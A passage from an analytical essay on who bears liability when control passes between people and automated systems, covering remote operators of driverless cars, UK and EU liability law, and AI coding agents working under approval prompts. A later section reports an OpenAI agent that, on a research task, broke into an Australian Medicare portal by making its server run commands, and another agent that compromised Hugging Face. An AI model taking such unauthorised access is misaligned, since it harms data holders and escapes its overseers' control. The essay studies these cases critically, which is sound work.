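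Several other companies described similar arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks. May Mobility's staff can suggest or approve manoeuvres outside the car's usual limits, but the software can reject or delay them. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training at the time of its letter.

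Tesla gives its remote staff more power. In its letter to Markey, Tesla states that they may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph. Tesla later filed a crash report with the US road-safety regulator about a "remote operator collision", according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

Communication delays matter more for steering than for advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time. None of the seven companies the office asked would disclose how often remote workers help their cars, so outsiders cannot tell how much these services depend on people.

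### When the advice is wrong

Advice can change what a car does even when the software has the final say. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not determine the cause.

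Markey's staff argue that the incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their software will ignore dangerous advice. They are right that the software's ability to reject advice is not a reliable safeguard. The software can check a suggested path against its sensor data, but when it requests an answer because the situation is unclear, that answer is harder to check. Their suggestion that a slow connection may have been to blame is less convincing, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay to its US centres at 150 milliseconds and the bus was standing still.

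Under the British scheme, if driving on had been an offence, the self-driving entity would probably have to answer for it. The agent's mistake would protect the entity only if it breached the deployer's licensing requirements and was the whole cause of the offence. That would be hard to show when the software was free to reject the agent's answer. A company also makes it harder to blame its staff for what the car does when it insists that they only advise.

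Waymo develops the software and runs the service, so it would probably pay in either role. The distinction would matter more if one company developed the software and another employed the remote staff. Half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where outside firms help oversee them, so a negligence claim could also name those firms.

A remote worker who steers a car is controlling it, so a British court would probably treat them as its driver. They could not claim to be a user-in-charge, because a user-in-charge has to be inside the car. A Tesla employee steering at 10 mph could therefore face personal liability that a Waymo agent answering a question would not.

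Individuals can also face consequences that the law doesn't impose. According to Waymo's letter, an agent who makes a mistake immediately loses their certification and must retrain before returning to work. This may be a sensible safety measure, but if the company treats every wrong answer as the agent's failure, it may overlook a badly worded question or an unclear camera image, and the agent becomes a small-scale example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

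Remote staff can also help after something goes wrong. When another Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reports. The British scheme makes the licensed deployer responsible for this kind of work.

### The European Union's route

The EU has no equivalent of the user-in-charge. Each member state sets its own driving offences, while EU law covers defective products and the design of high-risk AI. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

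The directive treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or through the cloud. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after it is sold. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise later from software updates under their control, or from failing to supply updates needed for safety.

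An injured person must normally prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. With a learned policy this could be almost impossible, because the evidence is in the company's logs. The directive helps in several ways:

- Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
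- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In most circumstances, it can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described is therefore still possible in some cases.

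For bystanders, the biggest difference from *Benavides* is that the manufacturer owes them no less when someone else was also at fault. If a defective car and a careless driver together injure a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover part of it from the driver. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was careless.

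The directive does not cover a hospital that trains its robot operators badly or a taxi company that employs too few remote staff. Claims against them require proof of fault under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by presuming a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A complaint about a deployer's conduct may therefore be much harder to win than one about the product.

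Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the person supervising them can understand their limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Under a separate article, deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

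These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and toys. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because they have their own EU safety rules. However, the Commission must take the article into account when writing new rules for AI in vehicles.

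Article 14 comes closer than the British Act to describing what someone with a stop button needs, but it does not establish who pays if that person fails. It could still affect who pays, because a missing or useless stop control might breach a mandatory safety rule, which could lead a court to presume the product was defective.

### The case for and against deciding in advance

Clear rules let people know what they would be responsible for before they get into a car. They can also speed up compensation, since an insurer that must pay first has less reason to wait for a dispute about software to end. The strongest argument for such rules is that they can place the cost on whoever can prevent the harm.

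Suppose a software defect will cause £5 million of injuries and would cost £2 million to fix. A company that expects to pay for all the injuries saves £3 million by fixing it. A company that expects courts to assign it a third of the blame would pay about £1.7 million for the injuries, so it saves money by leaving the defect in place, even though the users cannot fix it themselves. This reasoning depends on the company bearing the full cost of the injuries, which a fine under the British Act may not achieve if the maximum is too low.

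Fixed rules can also make users less careful. If a user-in-charge sees that the car is about to hit a cyclist and does nothing, they keep their immunity for the way the car drives. If they grab the wheel, they become the driver and may have to answer for a clumsy attempt to help. Doing nothing is legally safer, even though the law gives them some protection if they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

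Most people would probably brake anyway, and a general duty to watch for such moments would bring back the task people perform so badly. A narrower duty to act on a danger the user has noticed would avoid this problem, but prosecutors would struggle to prove what the user had noticed.

Another objection is that rules written in advance may not suit the machines that companies later build. The British government can amend older traffic laws by regulation and change the conditions of an individual authorisation. These powers help when, for example, a new car needs a longer handover period, but they help less with a machine that never hands over control.

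### When there is no moment of handover

The British rules depend on being able to tell whether a person or the car's equipment is in control at a given moment. They suit traded control but work much less well for shared control, because a blending controller continuously mixes both parties' commands.

Suppose a car hands over steering to a person, with the software's share falling steadily from 100% to 0% over 10 seconds. After 6 seconds, the person supplies 60% of the steering command and the software 40%. If the car hits something at that moment, the law could hold the person responsible as the driver despite the software's share, or give them immunity as a user-in-charge even though they did most of the steering.

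The authorisation could count the feature as off once the software's share falls below half. The company would then be responsible for a crash after 4.9 seconds and the driver for one after 5.1 seconds, although the software's share would have fallen only from 51% to 49%. The rule would be certain but would have little to do with what each party contributed. A company would also have a reason to propose a threshold that made the driver responsible as early as possible, so the regulator would need to examine the threshold as closely as the software.

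A car that always blends the two commands could not pass the self-driving test, because a person would always be partly in control. That person would remain an ordinary driver even if the software supplied 90% of the steering. If blending two safe commands caused a collision, as with the wheelchair and the post, the driver would have no immunity from prosecution, but they might still have a good defence because their own steering was safe.

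Product liability fits this case better because it does not require finding the moment when control changed hands. The blending rule is part of the car's design, so an injured bystander could argue that its flaw makes the car defective. If the argument succeeded, the manufacturer would owe the bystander full compensation under the EU directive, whatever the driver's share of the steering. If the driver were injured instead, the court could reduce the compensation for careless steering, but it would need a record of both commands and the weight given to each.

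## Software agents working under a person's approval

A software agent built on a language model shows the person an approval prompt describing what it is about to do, then waits for a click. This creates a clear moment of handover, which blended steering lacks. The click also leaves a dated record, which should make responsibility easy to trace, but people approve almost everything, and many switch the prompts off.

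### How the work passes back and forth

The person types a task, such as "find out why the tests fail and fix it". The model receives that text with instructions from the company that built the product and the contents of any files the model has opened. It then writes a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, edit a file or load a web page. An ordinary program around the model either carries out the request or holds it for approval. The program returns the result to the model, which writes its next request, and this repeats until the model reports that it has finished.

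The rule for which actions need approval is usually part of the program surrounding the model, and it serves as an arbitration rule. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid these repeated prompts. A sandbox isolates the agent's tools so that they can do little damage, but someone has to configure it for each new capability. Another setting turns off all prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

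Switching the prompts off therefore turns step-by-step approval into supervisory control, even though the person and the task stay the same.

### Reading a permission from an instruction

Even with approval prompts on, the model has to work out what the task allows. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for a desktop clean-up and a model that deletes all the files. The user probably wanted the files sorted into folders. Like the robot arm that infers a goal from a joystick, the agent has to estimate which of several possible intentions lies behind the input.

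A software agent gets less information about what its user wants than the arm does. The arm receives new joystick movements many times a second, and a user can correct it as soon as it heads for the wrong cup. A software agent may get one sentence and then work for half an hour. If the user stays silent during that time, they may be content with the work or they may be away.

How sure the agent should be before acting depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a question takes half a minute of the user's time, and wrongly deleting the files would cost five hours, or 300 minutes. If p is the probability that the user meant deletion, acting without asking is better only when:

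(1 − p) × 300 < 0.5, so p > 0.998

If the agent only moves the files into folders, which takes two minutes to undo, the threshold drops to 0.75. An agent that used the same threshold for moving and deleting files would either ask for approval too often or eventually delete something important.

Unlike the user of the joystick-controlled arm, a person directing a software agent may lack the authority to approve what it does. The arm's user is entitled to pick up either cup, so a correct guess about the goal is enough. But a person can want an agent to fetch data from someone else's server without having the right to allow it, and even an accurate estimate of that person's wishes does not provide permission. Agents have also treated routine instructions as permission for unsafe changes.

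### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. The share of prompts refused therefore fell from 7% to 3%, which could mean that the agent had improved, that users had stopped reading them, or both.

A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful user refuses exactly those 30, while a careless user refuses 30 at random and catches, on average, about one harmful request. Both have an approval rate of 97%, just as the careful and careless operators had the same share on Douer and Meyer's measure. Usage records alone don't show which requests a user should have refused, so to tell the two users apart, a researcher would have to plant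 harmful requests among routine ones and count how many each user caught.

Anthropic also studied how supervision changes as people gain experience. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reproduces the main findings of that 2026 study, and jc-aiwiki, a third-party summary, gives more of the figures:

| Measure | Earlier or less experienced | Later or more experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Use of full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions or more) |
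| Interruptions by the user | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% (experienced users) |
| Longest stretches of uninterrupted work | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

The last row describes only the most extreme cases, the top 0.1%. The median stretch of work stayed at about 45 seconds.

Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. They seem to have moved from vetting each action to watching the work as a whole, which may be sensible, since someone who has seen hundreds of sessions knows better when to step in. Anthropic describes a steady build-up of trust but accepts that some users may simply have been changing the default settings to suit themselves, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reposts part of the study. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the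 product enough to continue, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

People who interrupt an agent more often are not necessarily catching its dangerous actions. They may interrupt because the agent has misunderstood the task or is taking too long. An interruption can also come too late, for example after the agent has deleted a file.

Anthropic has since made "auto mode", in which software does much of the approving, the default on several of its plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. The safety comparison supports the change, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and beating a reviewer who approves 97% of requests may not be difficult. The productivity figure is weaker evidence, because the teams that adopted auto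 mode early may already have been more productive.

### When an approval is evidence of a decision

A click on an approval prompt shows that the person decided on the action only if a record also establishes that the prompt made the likely effects clear, that the person had time to read it, and that they could realistically have refused.

Suppose an agent asks to run a script called "cleanup", the user approves, and the script deletes a client's database. If the prompt showed the words "permanently delete the client database", the approval is good evidence that the user decided to delete it, or was at least seriously careless. If the prompt showed only the script's name, the approval shows only that the user agreed to run a script with that name. The agent may even have written the script itself earlier, in a step the user approved because creating a file seemed harmless.

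The number of earlier prompts also matters. Anthropic reported in a later study that average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, which is long enough for a habit to form. Someone who has approved 400 harmless requests since Monday has learned that approving is safe, and the next prompt looks like the others. A company that displays a warning of the same size and colour for every action has helped to create that habit. It could do better by asking less often and making dangerous requests look different.

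A user who switches the prompts off also makes a decision, but a more general one. They accept that the agent will act unseen, but they haven't considered any particular act. If the product came with auto mode on, we may not be able to infer even that acceptance. Many users probably leave the default alone, as many people did with the dial in Collier and colleagues' study, so the company that chose it bears more responsibility.

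### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent broke into an Australian government website. The agent was an internal OpenAI model that no customer was using at the time, and its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this account, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

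OpenAI later explained the method in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The model had made the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read patients' records or deleted anything.

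The task was innocent, and the person who set it could reasonably have expected a summary of published statistics. That person had no authority over the Medicare server, so the agent could not have inferred valid permission from the instruction. After the first refusal, the agent had evidence that it was not allowed to access the data.

#### Who could have stopped it

The breach took place during training and evaluation. OpenAI's later search for such incidents covered "billions" of runs, far too many for people to approve each step, so the important decisions were made before the run started. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model lacked the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. Whoever set up the run could have restricted the agent's internet access, or had the software stop the agent after a failed attempt to reach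 private data.

Services Australia could have prevented this breach by fixing the flaw in its server. The flaw was a cause, but it does not excuse OpenAI, any more than a weak lock excuses a burglar. The agency's staff also had no chance to intervene. The agent got in at about 4 or 5 in the morning, and the agency began investigating only after OpenAI's email arrived.

#### When the government knew

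The dates below are Australian. Reports that date the breach to 18 June use the date in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
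| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's disclosure reaches the Australian public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs, after another of its agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then waited at least 29 days to tell Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It sent its message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

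The government was also slow, taking nine days to pass the news from a shared inbox to the prime minister's office. But OpenAI had known for at least three times as long before it wrote to the government. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained disclosure had taken "way too long". The delay mattered because the flaw stayed open throughout, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

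#### Who accepted responsibility

OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and said that the models had acted "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). Kwon also told the committee about new measures to prevent a repeat. Pearlman (2026) notes in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear.

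Kwon's phrase is accurate, but it refers only to the missing instruction. OpenAI had decided to run an agent with fewer safeguards and a route to the internet. Those decisions make it hard to call the breach a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, even if nobody at the company could have predicted that this agent would attack this server.

The case also had no operator like Rafaela Vasquez in Tempe. No one person was there to stop the system, so there was no obvious individual to blame, and the blame went to the company. If a contractor had been approving actions that night, the company might have blamed human error in its apology.

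An apology does not settle liability. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, treats such incidents as a new category of cyber risk. One offence that might apply, section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, covers a person who intends to cause access to restricted data and knows that the access is unauthorised. This offence suits a human hacker much better than a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for, because prosecutors would struggle to prove intent or knowledge if everyone at OpenAI learned of the breach weeks later.

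### What OpenAI asks of a model when instructions run out

A month after that apology, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions do not cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

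Faithfulness is the foundation of the five values, but it does not always override the others. A "chain of command" resolves conflicts between instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes its levels: OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, "developers" direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean the businesses that build products on its models, many of which are deployers in the sense used here. A user's wishes therefore carry great weight, but they cannot change a boundary that OpenAI has fixed.

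OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), it says the model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not bypass monitoring, correction or shutdown. This is close to Soares and colleagues' definition of corrigibility, although writing down an aim is very different from their mathematical problem of giving a system a reason to comply.

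When an instruction is unclear, the model must avoid following the words too literally or privately deciding what the person "really" wants and acting on that. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the example of a user who wants to send an angry email and might regret it later. The model can raise the possibility of regret, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's later view as a decision the user has already made. It should ask when necessary or offer a safer alternative, and it must not get around a prohibition by handing the forbidden step to another agent.

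In March 2026, OpenAI gave one reason for this restraint: if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be making moral judgments on a very broad scale. This is a good argument against letting one company's values override those of millions of users. It is less helpful when a user's instruction would harm someone outside the conversation, so the firm boundaries are still necessary.

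Under a new rule directly relevant to the Medicare breach, a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task appears to be a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. An agent that followed this rule would not excuse a break-in by assuming that the server was part of a test. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects can be just as real. He also regrets that users can now override a related principle on controlling and communicating side effects, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases.

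OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document, so a deployer cannot rely on it to describe what an agent will do. It may still matter in a dispute, much as Tesla's owner's manual did in *Benavides*, because it is a public record of what the company thought its product should do.

### The chatbot that Air Canada tried to disown

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, dealt with a similar question. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket being issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied after travelling. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after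 travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether the words came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was less reliable than another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

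The decision is good authority for the modest point that a deployer using software to communicate with the public should expect to be held responsible for the software's statements. It does not bind other courts, and nobody in the case had approved the chatbot's answer. It also leaves open who is responsible when an agent goes beyond the task its user gave it.

### California's bar on blaming the machine

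Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone may not argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law therefore rules out the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada.

Even when a company may not argue that the agent acted on its own, a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, such as carelessness or a defect. The company can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of other people or companies. Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines can therefore return, because the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, and in some cases that will be true.

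Suppose a customer in California had given the Medicare task to a commercial agent, and the agent had broken into a company's server. Neither the customer nor the developer could use the agent's autonomy as a defense. The customer could argue that the request to research medical spending was harmless and that the developer had trained the agent. The developer might reply that the customer had switched off the approval prompts. A jury would then have to divide the fault, as in *Benavides*, and the agent would not be a party to the case.

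### Whether an agent's acts are its user's acts

Some people would go further and treat whatever an agent does as something its user did. The user chose the task, gets the benefit and can often decide how closely to supervise. Under this rule, an injured person could sue the user without having to investigate a neural network. The rule would also discourage users from giving an agent access to a bank account or a company's servers and then leaving the agent unsupervised.

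The rule works best for contracts. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. If an agent with access to a shop's ordering system buys 100 chairs, the seller needs to know that the order is binding. The shop is better placed than the seller to set a spending limit.

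The case for holding users responsible is much weaker when the agent harms strangers, because users cannot fix the model, while the developer can test it on thousands of tasks and correct it for everyone at once. An outsider may also have manipulated the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page it read.

Responsibility should therefore depend on what the user could see and control. A user who read a clear warning and approved the deletion of somebody else's files is responsible for that deletion. A user who set a harmless task and left the default settings alone is much less responsible, and the developer or deployer should usually bear the cost of a break-in that followed. The EU's product rules already lean toward this approach for defective software. A user who approved the harmful step without understanding it falls between these cases. In the Medicare breach, the agent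 sent its instructions through a public reporting page, and a prompt asking permission to query that page would have looked routine to almost anyone.
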